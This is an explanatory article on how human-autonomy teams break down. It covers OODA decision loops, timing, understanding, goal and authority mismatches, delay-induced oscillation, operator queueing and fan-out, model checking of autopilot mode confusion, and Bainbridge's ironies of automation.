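# Failure analysis of human-autonomy teams: how mismatched human and machine decisions cause breakdowns

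## How people and autonomous machines share decisions

A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and at least one machine that can choose its own actions, working interdependently on a shared task. Examples include a pilot flying beside an uncrewed aircraft and a rescue worker searching a disaster area with a drone that picks its own route. The person and the machine each take in the situation, interpret it and act, and each one's actions change what the other must deal with next. Failure analysis of such teams is the study of how they break down and whether anyone could have found the weakness before it did harm.

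### What makes a machine part of a team

Researchers studied people working with automation for decades before they began to speak of teams. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) explain the change in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* by comparing an autopilot with a drone that replaces a pilot's human wingman. The autopilot does a narrow job that its makers programmed in advance, and the pilot treats it as one more control. With the drone, the pilot has to rely on a machine whose actions cannot be checked beforehand. On this account, automation works only in the conditions that its designer or operator set for it, while autonomy can respond to situations that nobody designed it for and has some authority to direct its own actions.

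The distinction is blurry. Lyons and colleagues themselves write that, since machines are deterministic, it "lies in the eye of the human beholder". *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a National Academies study of military teams, treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on the particular action and on whom the actor is autonomous from. A spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that action, while a soldier who may fire only on an order has low autonomy for firing.

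The committee's definition of a team excludes tools because they lack interdependence. An infantry soldier relies on a map and a helmet, but the committee does not count either as a team member. It also does not count a group of people as a team if they report to the same officer but receive separate orders.

Some researchers object to calling machines "teammates". The best known of them, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, prefers "supertool" or "active appliance" and expects that the promise of a perfect teammate will mislead users. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the debate, adds that the term makes it unclear who is responsible and can lead people to trust the machine too much or to avoid it. The National Academies committee replied that team membership has never implied equal authority or ability (armies have long worked with animals), and that machines need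 more coordination as they become more capable. It also conceded that the AI systems of its day fell well short of what an effective teammate has to do. The choice of word matters little for failure analysis, because a machine that steers itself can steer too late or in a direction its operator does not want, whatever it is called.

The loose use of the word "team" makes studies hard to compare. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experiments by how the members depended on one another, who led and how they communicated. In the largest group, with 18 experiments, one AI system made a recommendation and one person took the final decision. The next largest, with 11, had three or more members acting together under shared leadership. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer from one type to another. They are probably right, because a pilot who shares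 a mission with a machine can come into conflict with its decisions in far more ways than someone who accepts or rejects its label on a photograph.

### Boyd's OODA loop

Comparing a person's decisions with a machine's requires describing both in the same terms. The usual description is a decision loop, a repeated cycle in which a person or machine takes in information, interprets it, chooses and acts. John Boyd, a United States Air Force colonel, studied fighter combat in the Korean and Vietnam wars and divided the cycle into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). Leslie Blaha's *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* discusses each stage in turn.

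In the observe stage, the person gathers information from the senses, instruments, other people, and unfolding events. Goals affect this stage because people look for the information they need.

In the orient stage, which Boyd thought crucial, the person makes sense of that information. The person combines new information with previous experience, cultural traditions and what Boyd called genetic heritage, and keeps taking apart and rebuilding a mental model, an internal picture of what is happening and what will happen next. Orientation also guides observation and action directly, which Boyd called "implicit guidance and control", as when an experienced driver corrects the steering without deliberating.

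The person then decides on a course of action or decides to keep looking. Boyd's own diagram, in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, labels the decision "hypothesis" and the action "test".

In the act stage, the person carries out the choice. The results return to the loop only through the observe stage, so the person cannot learn from an action until its consequences are visible and the person has interpreted them. This is a weakness in a team because, if the machine cancels out the effect of the person's action, the person's next decision starts from a misleading result.

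According to INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010), the popular rule that the shorter loop always wins is an oversimplification, and Boyd abhorred oversimplifications. Blaha also sees the main advantage as prediction rather than speed, since someone who can lay out another party's loop can better predict what that party will do. Boyd mostly had enemies in mind, but the same reasoning works for teammates.

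OODA is commonly criticised for describing decisions without modelling how people make them. A stricter model would use the available information to predict which action someone will choose, or at least how long the choice will take, but OODA predicts neither. Boyd often spoke of tempo, yet his diagram contains no durations. Blaha lists several attempts to fix these problems. Rousseau and Breton (2004) split each stage into programmable modules, Brehmer (2005) added delays to the loop, and Bryant (2006) proposed replacing it with a cycle in which people compare incoming information with a conceptual model of the situation. According to Small Wars Journal's *OODA Loops in Cyberspace*, Brehmer also objected that OODA has too many feedback paths to be a true loop.

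These objections are sound, so analysts should not use OODA on its own to predict whether a team will fail. It is still useful for finding interaction points, the places where the output of one party's decision loop becomes an input to the other's. To find them, an analyst needs to know which stage an output leaves and where it arrives, but does not need a theory of what happens in between. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) do this in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* with OODA² diagrams, which show a human and a machine loop side by side.

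### A loop for the machine, and two loops together

Blaha's machine loop has the same four stages as Boyd's. The machine observes through sensors and data streams, at a rate limited by its hardware and bandwidth. Its orient stage has five parts, as the human one does. Chip architecture replaces genetic heritage, an operating system replaces culture, and "machine intelligence" (trained parameters, databases, algorithms) replaces previous experience. The other two parts, new information and analysis and synthesis, appear in both loops, though people and computers handle them very differently. In the decide stage, the machine selects among the responses its programming or training allows, and it may choose several at once. Its actions may have physical effects, such as moving a vehicle, but Blaha notes that they often change only the machine's own processing and what appears on the operator's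 display.

Some of these pairings are strained; an operating system, for example, has little in common with a culture. The scheme's useful claim is that the human and machine orient stages contain different things, so a person and a machine can receive the same observation and interpret the situation differently. Blaha suggests also giving the machine models of its human operator so that it could predict what the operator is about to do or need. She warns that with a poor model, the machine would draw logical conclusions about the wrong human behaviour.

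She then joins the loops in two ways. In the looser arrangement, the person and machine run their loops concurrently. They share a goal but no memory, process information in different "languages", and communicate over noisy channels. A message from the machine is one of many inputs to the person's observe stage, and the person deals with it only on returning to that stage. Delays can therefore occur between sending and receiving a message, and again before the person uses it in a decision.

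In the tighter arrangement, which she calls integrated, the output of one party's act stage feeds directly into the other's observe stage. A satellite operator, for example, sees the satellite only through the machine's display and has no independent view to check it against. If either party drops out, the joint activity stops unless the designers have provided a way to return to the looser arrangement.

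The scheme is a conceptual proposal, and Blaha reports no experiment on it. It is useful only if it helps people find problems in real systems.

### A driver and a lane-keeping system

A car with a lane-keeping system is one of the most ordinary examples of a person and a machine sharing decisions. Designs vary by manufacturer, but in a simple version a camera detects the lane markings, software estimates the car's position between them and selects a steering correction, and a motor turns the wheel. This cycle repeats many times a second. Meanwhile, the driver watches the road and mirrors, judges the traffic and steers. By the standard of Lyons and colleagues, the system is closer to the autopilot than to the wingman, but it still works as an example here because it selects each correction without the driver's approval, and the driver has to take those corrections into account.

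Their loops meet at five interaction points:

1. The driver presses a button to switch the system on. The driver's action becomes an input to the machine.
2. The motor turns the wheel. The driver feels this through the hands and sees the car's path change.
3. The driver holds or turns the wheel. A sensor measures the force, and the software treats a light force as proof that the driver's hands are in place and a strong one as an override.
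4. The driver uses the turn signal. The software treats this as notice of a lane change and suspends its corrections.
5. The dashboard shows an icon or sounds a chime, which informs the driver whether the system is steering.

The road is not on the list. Both parties observe it, but separately and with different senses.

Four kinds of mismatch can arise at these points. A timing mismatch occurs when one party needs an answer or an action sooner than the other can give it, or acts on outdated information. Suppose the lane markings vanish and the system hands back the steering with a chime. The car is 1.8 metres wide and centred in a 3.5-metre lane, travelling at 30 metres per second and pointing one degree off the lane's direction. It has (3.5 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.85 metres to spare on each side and drifts sideways at 30 × sin 1° ≈ 0.52 metres per second, so it starts to cross the line after about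 1.6 seconds. In that time, a driver who was looking in the mirror has to hear the chime, look back at the road, work out what the chime means and steer.

In an understanding mismatch, the person and the machine interpret the situation differently, or one misinterprets what the other is doing. At roadworks, for example, a driver may follow the temporary yellow lines and assume that the driving system does too, while its camera is tracking the old white ones. The two sets of lines run parallel for a few hundred metres, so the mismatch has no visible effect over that distance.

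A goal mismatch occurs when the machine objective differs from operator intent. The machine objective is the quantity or rule the machine actually uses to select its actions, here the car's distance from the middle of the lane. Operator intent is what the person in charge wants to achieve in the present situation, including priorities that nobody entered into the machine. For example, a driver may move towards the centre line to give a cyclist more room. The machine objective doesn't include giving the cyclist room and favours returning to the middle over staying wide, so the system steers back towards the cyclist.

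In an authority mismatch, the person and the machine both act as the one in control, or neither does. For example, a driver and the steering motor may push the wheel in opposite directions. Nobody is steering if the driver swerves round a pothole, the software registers an override and goes into standby, and the driver then relaxes, expecting the system to carry on.

The pothole case also contains an understanding mismatch, and such overlaps are common. The four categories are a working division, not a standard one. Larwood and colleagues, for example, sort similar problems by whether people use the machine as its designers intended, and by properties of its output such as accuracy and stability. The four categories are useful because they help an analyst separate facts about an interaction point: when the output arrived, what the receiver took it to mean, how each party ranked the available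 actions, and whose action took effect.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A team's exposure to each mismatch depends partly on the person's role in the decision. A person is in the loop when the machine's action cannot take effect without their decision. A person is on the loop when they supervise a machine that acts by itself and can step in. A driver using lane-keeping is on the loop for each small correction, because the system turns the wheel before the driver can object. The experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools* included both arrangements under the names "consent" and "veto". In the consent condition, a software agent marked a target's type and the participant confirmed or changed the mark. In the veto condition, the agent's mark stood unless the participant changed it. In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022)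 regard teaming as a closer partnership than being either in or on the loop.

A person is out of the loop when, by design or because their attention has lapsed, they can no longer intervene in time or with enough understanding. Blaha calls out-of-the-loop errors the major cause of failure in human-machine teams, though she gives no count to support this. She adds that the machine can be out of the loop too, when it fails to receive something the person communicated and continues with incomplete observations. The more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. The glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls this the "automation conundrum", after work by Mica Endsley.

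Two human errors recur in accounts of human-autonomy teams. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because no alarm sounded. A mode error is taking an action that would be right in one mode of the machine while it is in another, such as letting go of the steering wheel while the driving system is in standby.

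### When nothing is broken

A component failure, such as a camera that stops working, a motor that jams or a driver who faints, is easy to recognise, at least afterwards. A breakdown is a failure of the team to do its task safely, with or without a failed component. In the cyclist case, an engineer who tested every part afterwards would find no fault. The camera located the markings correctly, the software computed the offset correctly, the motor delivered the commanded force, and the driver made a considerate, legal move.

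It is fair to fault the specification for omitting cyclists, and manufacturers often fix such a problem by adding the missing requirement once they know of it. But nobody can write down in advance everything an operator might intend, because intent depends on the situation. Checking each part against its own specification will not reveal a requirement that is missing from all of them. Engineers therefore also use methods that examine the commands passing between parties, such as STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts.

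Real failures often involve both a component's limits and the interaction between human and machine. For example, low sun blinds a car's camera, and the system hands control to the driver as its designers intended. Whether the car stays in its lane then depends on the warning chime, the driver, and the second and a half the driver has to respond.

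## What formal models predict when two decision-makers are mismatched

Estimating how much delay a team can tolerate, or how many requests one operator can answer, requires a formal model as well as Boyd's diagram. Such models describe a much simpler team than any real one. Four of them cover the main mechanisms: two parties correcting the same error, requests queuing for a busy person, an operator who is mistaken about a machine's mode, and a machine whose objective differs from its operator's intent.

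### Two parties correcting the same error

Suppose that a drone has drifted to one side of its planned track, and call the distance x. A remote pilot steers it back, and steers harder the further it has drifted, but the position on the pilot's screen is τ (tau) seconds old. A standard equation for this situation is

dx/dt = −K·x(t − τ)

The left side is the rate at which the error changes at time t. On the right, x(t − τ) is the error τ seconds earlier, K is the strength of the correction, and the minus sign means the correction works against the error. If K is 1.2 per second, a drift of 1 metre makes the pilot steer back at 1.2 metres per second.

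Without delay, the error shrinks smoothly to zero. With delay, the drone reaches its track while the screen still shows it off to one side, so the pilot keeps steering and overshoots, then does the same in the other direction. Whether these swings die out depends on the product Kτ. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) gives the boundaries for K = 1, which hold for any K if time is measured in units of 1/K. When Kτ is below 1/e (about 0.37), the error can disappear without overshooting. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the drone overshoots repeatedly, but by less each time. Above π/2, the swings grow without limit.

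At the limit of π/2, each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. It pushes against the error half the time and adds to it the other half, so the drone keeps swinging from side to side by the same amount. With any more delay, the corrections add to the error more than they reduce it, and the swings grow.

Now take some invented numbers. The pilot corrects at K = 1.2 per second on information 0.8 seconds old, so Kτ = 0.96. That is within the stable range, and solving the equation shows that each swing is about a fifth the size of the one before. Software at the ground station uses the same late position signal and corrects at the same rate, so it is also stable by itself. If both correct the same error, their rates add:

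dx/dt = −1.2·x(t − 0.8) − 1.2·x(t − 0.8) = −2.4·x(t − 0.8)

Kτ is now 1.92, which is over the limit. The drone swings from side to side about once every three seconds, and each swing is about 1.7 times as large as the last. A swing of 1 metre grows to 10 metres in about 13 seconds.

This authority mismatch arises even though every component works. The equation also covers the opposite mismatch, in which each party leaves the correction to the other, so K is zero and the error does not change.

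According to the equation, the team becomes stable again if each party halves its correction rate, which returns the total to 1.2 per second. The designers could instead leave both rates alone, but they would then have to cut the delay to below 0.65 seconds.

*Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) gives a worked example of a controller for a system with its own springiness and damping. The controller follows its target well when the delay is the one it was designed for. If an actuator adds further delay and the controller is not changed, it amplifies the response it is supposed to regulate. Controllers are therefore safe only for the arrangement their designers had in mind, and adding a second party is one way to change that arrangement. Blaha cites a related idea from military theory, that the best time to disrupt an opponent is between their act and observe stages, because the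 world then no longer matches what their action should have produced. A teammate who corrects the same error can cause this mismatch by accident.

Pilot-induced oscillation is a long-known version of this problem that involves only one person. The nose drops and the pilot pulls up, but the aircraft responds late. By then the pilot has pulled too far, so the nose rises too high and the pilot pushes it down, often harder. Some engineers prefer the term "aircraft-pilot coupling" because the older name seems to imply that the pilot alone is at fault. The delay equation supports their view, since τ includes the lag of the controls as well as the pilot's reaction time. Easing off the controls can stop the oscillation because gentler corrections reduce K. Automation that damps the same motion can raise the total K even if the pilot does nothing differently.

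The double-control example is close to a worst case because both parties are equally slow. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) analyses an equation that can combine an immediate correction with a delayed one, and finds that the delay affects stability only if the delayed correction is the stronger of the two. A lane-keeping system that responds almost instantly, and more strongly than the driver, should therefore not start to oscillate just because the driver is slow. The danger is greater when both parties depend on the same late signal, as in the drone example. The paper's main result is that a correction based on a mix of newer and older information is stable whenever a correction with a single fixed delay of the same average length is stable.

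Less reassuringly, people correct only intermittently. *To react or not to react?* (2014), a study of people balancing a virtual stick on a computer, models the operator with a passive phase, in which the stick falls freely, and an active phase, in which the operator corrects it. During the passive phase, the lean grows by a factor of e^(Δ/τ) in a time Δ, where τ here is the stick's time scale. If the operator's delay is short compared with τ, it only makes the swings somewhat larger.

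A person with such a habit does not have a constant K. In a team, they would probably leave small errors to the machine and join in only once an error had become large, so double control would appear only in difficult conditions.

### Requests that wait for a person

Many autonomous machines work unaided most of the time and call a person when they are stuck. Even if the person is quick, an answer can come too late because other machines are ahead in the queue. The simplest model has one operator, who answers requests in order of arrival. Requests come at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) per minute, and the operator can clear μ (mu) per minute on average, though some take longer than others. The ratio ρ = λ/μ (rho) is the share of the time that the operator is busy. The average wait before the operator starts on a request is

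ρ/(μ − λ)

On average, ρ/(1 − ρ) requests are ahead of a new one, counting the one the operator is working on, and each takes 1/μ minutes. Multiplying these two numbers gives the formula for the wait.

Suppose that an operator clears 2 requests a minute and that each machine asks for help every 10 minutes. These numbers are invented too.

| Machines | Requests per minute (λ) | Operator busy (ρ) | Average wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
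|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 minutes | 18% |
| 18 | 1.8 | 90% | 4.5 minutes | 74% |
| 24 | 2.4 | always | keeps growing | eventually all |

Going from 10 machines to 18 adds 80% to the operator's work and makes requests wait nine times as long. With 18 machines, the operator is still free a tenth of the time but cannot save that time for later. Requests arrive in clusters, and when the operator is nearly always busy, one cluster has not cleared before the next arrives. With 24 machines, 0.4 more requests arrive each minute than the operator can clear, so the backlog reaches 24 requests after an hour.

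In a real fleet of 24, the backlog would level off, because a machine that has stopped to wait does not send more requests. The operator can keep about 20 machines running, so at least 4 would be standing still at any time. These stops would be harmless for parcel-sorting robots but dangerous for vehicles in traffic.

The formula is also too optimistic because it assumes that machines get stuck independently of each other, but a power cut can stop many robotaxis at once.

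The number of machines that one person can run at the same time is known as "fan-out". Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, proposed a simple equation for it:

FO = AT/IT

Activity time (AT) is the average time a robot makes useful progress after a command. Interaction time (IT) is the time a person needs to deal with one robot. A car makes progress only while somebody is driving it, so AT and IT are about equal and one person can drive one car. A factory robot that takes a day to set up can run for months, so its fan-out is very high.

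In the queue example, each machine runs for 10 minutes and takes half a minute of the operator's time, so the fan-out is 10/0.5 = 20. But 20 machines send 2 requests a minute, which is as fast as the operator can clear them, so the queue formula gives an infinite wait. Fan-out is the fleet size at which the operator has no spare time, which makes it a poor staffing target when machines need prompt answers.

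Olsen and Wood tested their equation with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. Simple robots stopped at any obstacle, "bounce" robots tried to get round it, and "plan" robots worked out a route within a limited range. Participants directed all three types the same way, by dragging a marker to where the robot should go. The first participants often did just enough to collect their payment, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes, in which eight people competed, each with 18 robots.

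In mazes with 35% obstacles, participants kept an average of 1.46 simple robots, 2.94 bounce robots or 5.11 plan robots moving. With 22% obstacles, they kept an average of 9.09 plan robots moving. So fan-out depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on the robot and the person.

Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, because most of it is thinking. Instead, they divided activity time by fan-out and checked whether the result was the same for all three robots, as it should be if the equation is right and the interface does not change. With 35% obstacles, the values were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, and the differences were not statistically significant. But when they slowed down the bounce robots so that participants could keep more of them moving, the interaction effort per robot went up. They attribute this to having to monitor more robots and remember what each one was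 doing when returning to it.

A small slowdown can greatly lengthen waits in a busy queue. If switching between 18 machines slows the operator in the earlier example from 2 requests a minute to 1.9, the average wait rises from 4.5 minutes to about 9.5.

An operator's trust in the machines also affects fan-out. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure how long a robot could run unattended by letting it run until it got stuck, but their estimates were far too high. Real users stepped in sooner because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to deal with it. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) also used the time a robot can be left alone to predict the largest team one person could manage.

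Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, split that quantity into the time a robot can work unaided and the time its operator thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could run. The robot's ability set only an upper limit, and actual fan-out fell further below that limit the more the operator misjudged that ability. So an understanding mismatch can use up time that the robot's autonomy was supposed to free.

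*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* appears to contradict this, since it finds that the maximum team size is always at least as large as the fan-out estimate. It also finds that the order in which the operator serves the robots matters a lot, and that first come, first served is a poor rule for surveying an area. But these results come from mathematics and simulation, while Perkins and colleagues tested their model with people, so their study is the better guide for deciding how many machines to give a real operator.

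Operators can get past the limit by commanding machines in groups. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation based on three experiments, Perkins finds that large teams need group commands, but that these commands make operators less able to see and direct individual machines. An operator who shortens the queue this way may therefore be less likely to notice when one machine goes wrong.

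### Searching for mode confusion

A mismatch in understanding has no natural unit such as seconds or requests, but analysts can still model it by describing how the machine works and how the operator thinks it works, then looking for a situation in which the two descriptions differ. A computer can do this search using model checking, which represents a system as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them and tries the rules in every possible order to see whether the system can reach a state that breaks a stated requirement.

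*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applied model checking to an incident from a NASA study in which airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, entered that altitude, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, a function that levels the aircraft off at the chosen height. Near the top of the climb, the autopilot began to level off. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to climb faster. The autopilot resumed climbing, this time with no upper limit. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft eventually levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

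The capture had armed, but the autopilot disarmed it as the aircraft began to level off, because a separate levelling mode had taken over. When the captain turned the wheel, he cancelled that mode, and nothing was left to stop the climb. The only sign of this on the display was that "ALT" had disappeared from one window.

Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables, the mode that controls the climb and whether capture is armed. He gave the pilot's mental model just one variable, whether the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. In this model, once the pilot arms the capture it stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot turns it off. The requirement was that the pilot should expect the aircraft to level off exactly when the autopilot is set to do so, either because capture is armed or because levelling has begun. The program found a violation in 0.24 seconds, on a computer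 of about 2000:

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture in the autopilot | Capture in the pilot's mental model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | Off | Off |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Armed | Armed |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | Off | Armed |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Off | Armed |

In the third row, the pilot is wrong about the mechanism but right that the aircraft will level off, so the requirement still holds. A mental model can leave out a great deal without causing trouble. The requirement fails in the fourth row, where the pilot and autopilot predict different flight paths.

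The incident was already well known, so this result alone would not be impressive. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had analysed it by hand and proposed repairing the design by keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby checked the repaired design, the program found another mismatch. If the pilot chose to hold the current altitude during a climb, the new design disarmed capture, but capture stayed armed in the pilot's mental model. Rushby changed that and found a further mismatch, in which pressing the capture button a second time, after levelling had begun, switched off capture but did not stop the aircraft levelling off.

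He removed this last problem by making the autopilot ignore the button during levelling. The program then found no mismatch in any of the seven states the system could reach. Rushby says the best solution was not obvious, and a button that sometimes does nothing could well surprise a pilot too. The mismatches in the repaired designs are better evidence for the method than the original finding, because Leveson and Palmer had not reported them.

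Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could flip the pilot's belief about the capture at any time, which produced many mismatches. He then added a light that was on whenever capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. After that, no action by the pilot led to a surprise. But the model doesn't represent how long things take, so its pilot always has time to read the light. The captain in the simulator acted a tenth of a second after the display changed, so a light would probably not have helped him.

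A display can also make it impossible to form a correct mental model. A lane-keeping system might show the same grey icon in two situations. In one, the driver has overridden the steering and it will resume by itself; in the other, the camera has lost the lane and the driver must switch the system back on. Even drivers who know the manual well cannot tell from the icon what will happen when they relax their grip. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, in work that Rushby cites, described an autopilot then in use whose pilots could not accurately predict the results of some of their actions. Their work usefully complements Rushby's by focusing on what the display shows, since more training cannot supply information the display omits.

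Rushby gives another example of an automatic mode complicating simple behaviour. In an autopilot's vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs at the rate the pilot selects and stops at the selected altitude if that altitude is still ahead. This rule is easy to learn, but near the target altitude a capture mode engages automatically, and the rule no longer covers every effect of turning a dial.

Rushby also suggests using the method to find out what conversion training should cover, by checking the mental model of a pilot trained on one type of airliner against the autopilot of another. He proposes measuring a system's complexity by the size of the simplest adequate mental model of it. If that model needs many states, the system may be too complicated for people to operate reliably.

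Every result of this kind describes a model, and the real machine only indirectly. Rushby says he does not know whether his description matches the real autopilots. He also had no access to any pilot's mental model, so he used one that seemed plausible. He argues that searching a simplified model completely usually finds more problems than testing part of the real system, but his evidence comes from computer hardware and communication protocols, where nobody has to guess what a person believes.

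*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, makes a similar qualification, describing formal verification as proving things about "an appropriately scaled model". *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined model checking with a simulation that includes the passage of time. Including time seems the right direction, given how much depended on a tenth of a second in the MD-88 case.

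### When the machine's objective differs from the operator's intent

A machine may pursue the wrong objective even when its operator understands it perfectly and can reach it at once. In an example with invented numbers, a drone is searching for a missing walker at two sites, a moor of 10 square kilometres and a wood of 4. Each site takes 25 minutes to search, since the drone has to fly more slowly among the trees. After talking to the family, the operator thinks there is a 70% chance that the walker is in the wood and a 20% chance that she is on the moor. The drone's objective is to cover as much ground as possible, but the operator wants the most likely site checked. We assume that the drone always finds the walker if it searches the right site, and that flying between the sites takes no time.

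With 50 minutes of battery, the drone searches the moor and then the wood. The chance of finding the walker is 90%, the same as if it had started with the wood. The mismatch may delay help by 25 minutes, but the search will probably look like a success.

With 25 minutes of battery, the drone can search only one site. It picks the moor because the search area there is larger, at 10 square kilometres compared with 4 in the wood. The chance of finding the walker on the moor is 20%. The operator would have picked the wood, where the chance is 70%.

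The drone had the same objective in both searches. It ranked searching both sites first, then searching only the moor, then only the wood. The operator also ranked searching both sites first, but put the wood above the moor. Their disagreement hardly mattered while the battery was large enough to search both sites. The smaller battery ruled out that plan, leaving only the two they ranked differently. Shortages of time, fuel or staff have the same effect in other systems because they force the team to choose between things it could previously have had together.

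Success in easy tests is therefore weak evidence that a machine's objective matches its operator's intent. A hundred searches with a full battery would end the same way under either objective. The only clue would be that the drone always went to the larger site first, and nobody has much reason to worry about that while every search succeeds. A better test gives the drone too little battery to search everything and checks what it leaves out. Improving the drone's flying would not fix the mismatch, because a more capable drone with the same objective would just search the moor more efficiently.

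The operator can still step in, but each minute of delay lowers the chance of finding the walker by 2 percentage points. If the operator redirects the drone after 10 minutes, it has searched 40% of the moor and has enough battery left for 60% of the wood, so the chance is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 70% = 50%. If the operator is also looking after 17 other machines and reaches this one after the 4.5-minute wait in the queue example, the chance has already fallen by 9 points.

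One fix is to have the drone maximise the chance of finding the walker instead of the area it covers, so that it chooses the wood. This works only if someone enters the probabilities and keeps them up to date. The operator may also have priorities that this goal leaves out, such as finishing the wood before dark or keeping the drone away from a rescue helicopter, and these can go unnoticed until a shortage forces a choice that depends on them.

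### Three patterns of failure in adaptive systems

Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* examines the same kinds of problems without equations. It describes three patterns of failure in systems that adjust to changing conditions, with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management.

In decompensation, a system runs out of capacity to adapt as one disturbance follows another. Often, an automatic process at first compensates for a growing problem, which hides it, and performance collapses when the process reaches its limit. For example, an autopilot may hold the wings level against a slowly worsening imbalance, so the crew see nothing unusual until the autopilot reaches its limit and they must take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly.

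The queue behaves similarly. An operator with 18 machines still answers every request, so a manager who counts only the answers will miss the problem, which shows up as a growing wait.

People or machines work at cross-purposes when their actions make sense in their own roles but harm the system as a whole. Both parties in the double-control example do this, as did the air traffic controller and the collision-avoidance system that gave one crew opposite instructions before the 2002 collision over Überlingen. The search drone example also fits, though only one of the two parties acts in it.

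The remaining pattern is getting stuck in outdated behaviours, which happens when a system relies too heavily on what worked before. For example, a rescue team has always used its drone with a full battery, so it never checks where the drone goes first. The MD-88 captain may be another example, since his idea of the capture function would have worked on any climb in which he left the controls alone while the aircraft levelled off.

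The patterns apply to far more situations than the equations do, including those in which nobody could measure K or μ. However, they contain no thresholds. An analyst can use them to say that a control room is at risk of decompensation, but needs something like the queue formula to say whether it starts at 12 machines or at 20.

### What the models leave out

All four models assume that a person's behaviour is fixed, but people change how they work when a situation gets worse. A pilot may correct harder as the swings grow, which raises K at the worst moment, or may realise what is happening and let go. An operator with a long queue may start to approve requests after a glance. Under the queue formula, this looks like an improvement because μ rises and the wait falls, though more of the answers may be wrong.

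The models also account for little of how attention and memory work. Rushby points out that his method cannot detect problems that arise because an operator has trouble recalling the right mental model or has too much to attend to. His forgetful pilot is a partial exception, but that pilot forgets at random, while real people are more likely to forget when they are busy or tired.

Another omission is recovery. Rushby's program stops when it finds a mismatch, whereas the captain in the simulator noticed that something was wrong and levelled the aircraft. Woods (2025) describes how Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, tracing how mismatches between human roles, machine roles and the actual situation develop and how people resolve them. A model of that process would have to include what the crew could see, how long they took to doubt the automation, and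 which controls still worked by then.

The models also do not give the odds that a mismatch will occur in practice. The program that found the MD-88 mismatch can show that a sequence of events is possible, but not how likely it is. Researchers in the NASA study had to watch crews fly to count altitude deviations. They observed five, including the captain's climb past 5,000 feet, among twenty-two crews flying realistic two-hour missions.

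## What controlled experiments show

Formal models show which breakdowns can happen if people behave as assumed, and experiments test how people actually behave. A researcher gives some participants more automation, less time or a less reliable machine than others, keeps the rest of the task the same and compares the results. If the researcher assigns participants at random, a difference too large to be luck probably comes from whatever the researcher changed.

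In most experiments on human-autonomy teams, a machine stops doing its job or does it wrongly, and a person has to step in.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why stepping in is hard, and it predates most of the experiments. In the industrial plants it describes, designers had automated as much as they could because they considered human operators unreliable. The operators were left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These were usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed, and automation had removed the practice that both tasks require.

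An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below the target. The experienced operator knows how strongly to correct and when, and Bainbridge argued that these skills fade first when people stop using them. In the delay equation, an operator out of practice has a badly chosen K, and may set the plant oscillating and then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

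Operators who take over also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once doesn't get that preparation.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, no person can check those decisions as the computer makes them.

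Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them simulators if that idea seemed "laughable". She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously instead of masking a growing fault. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would be adequate, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The last irony she described was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

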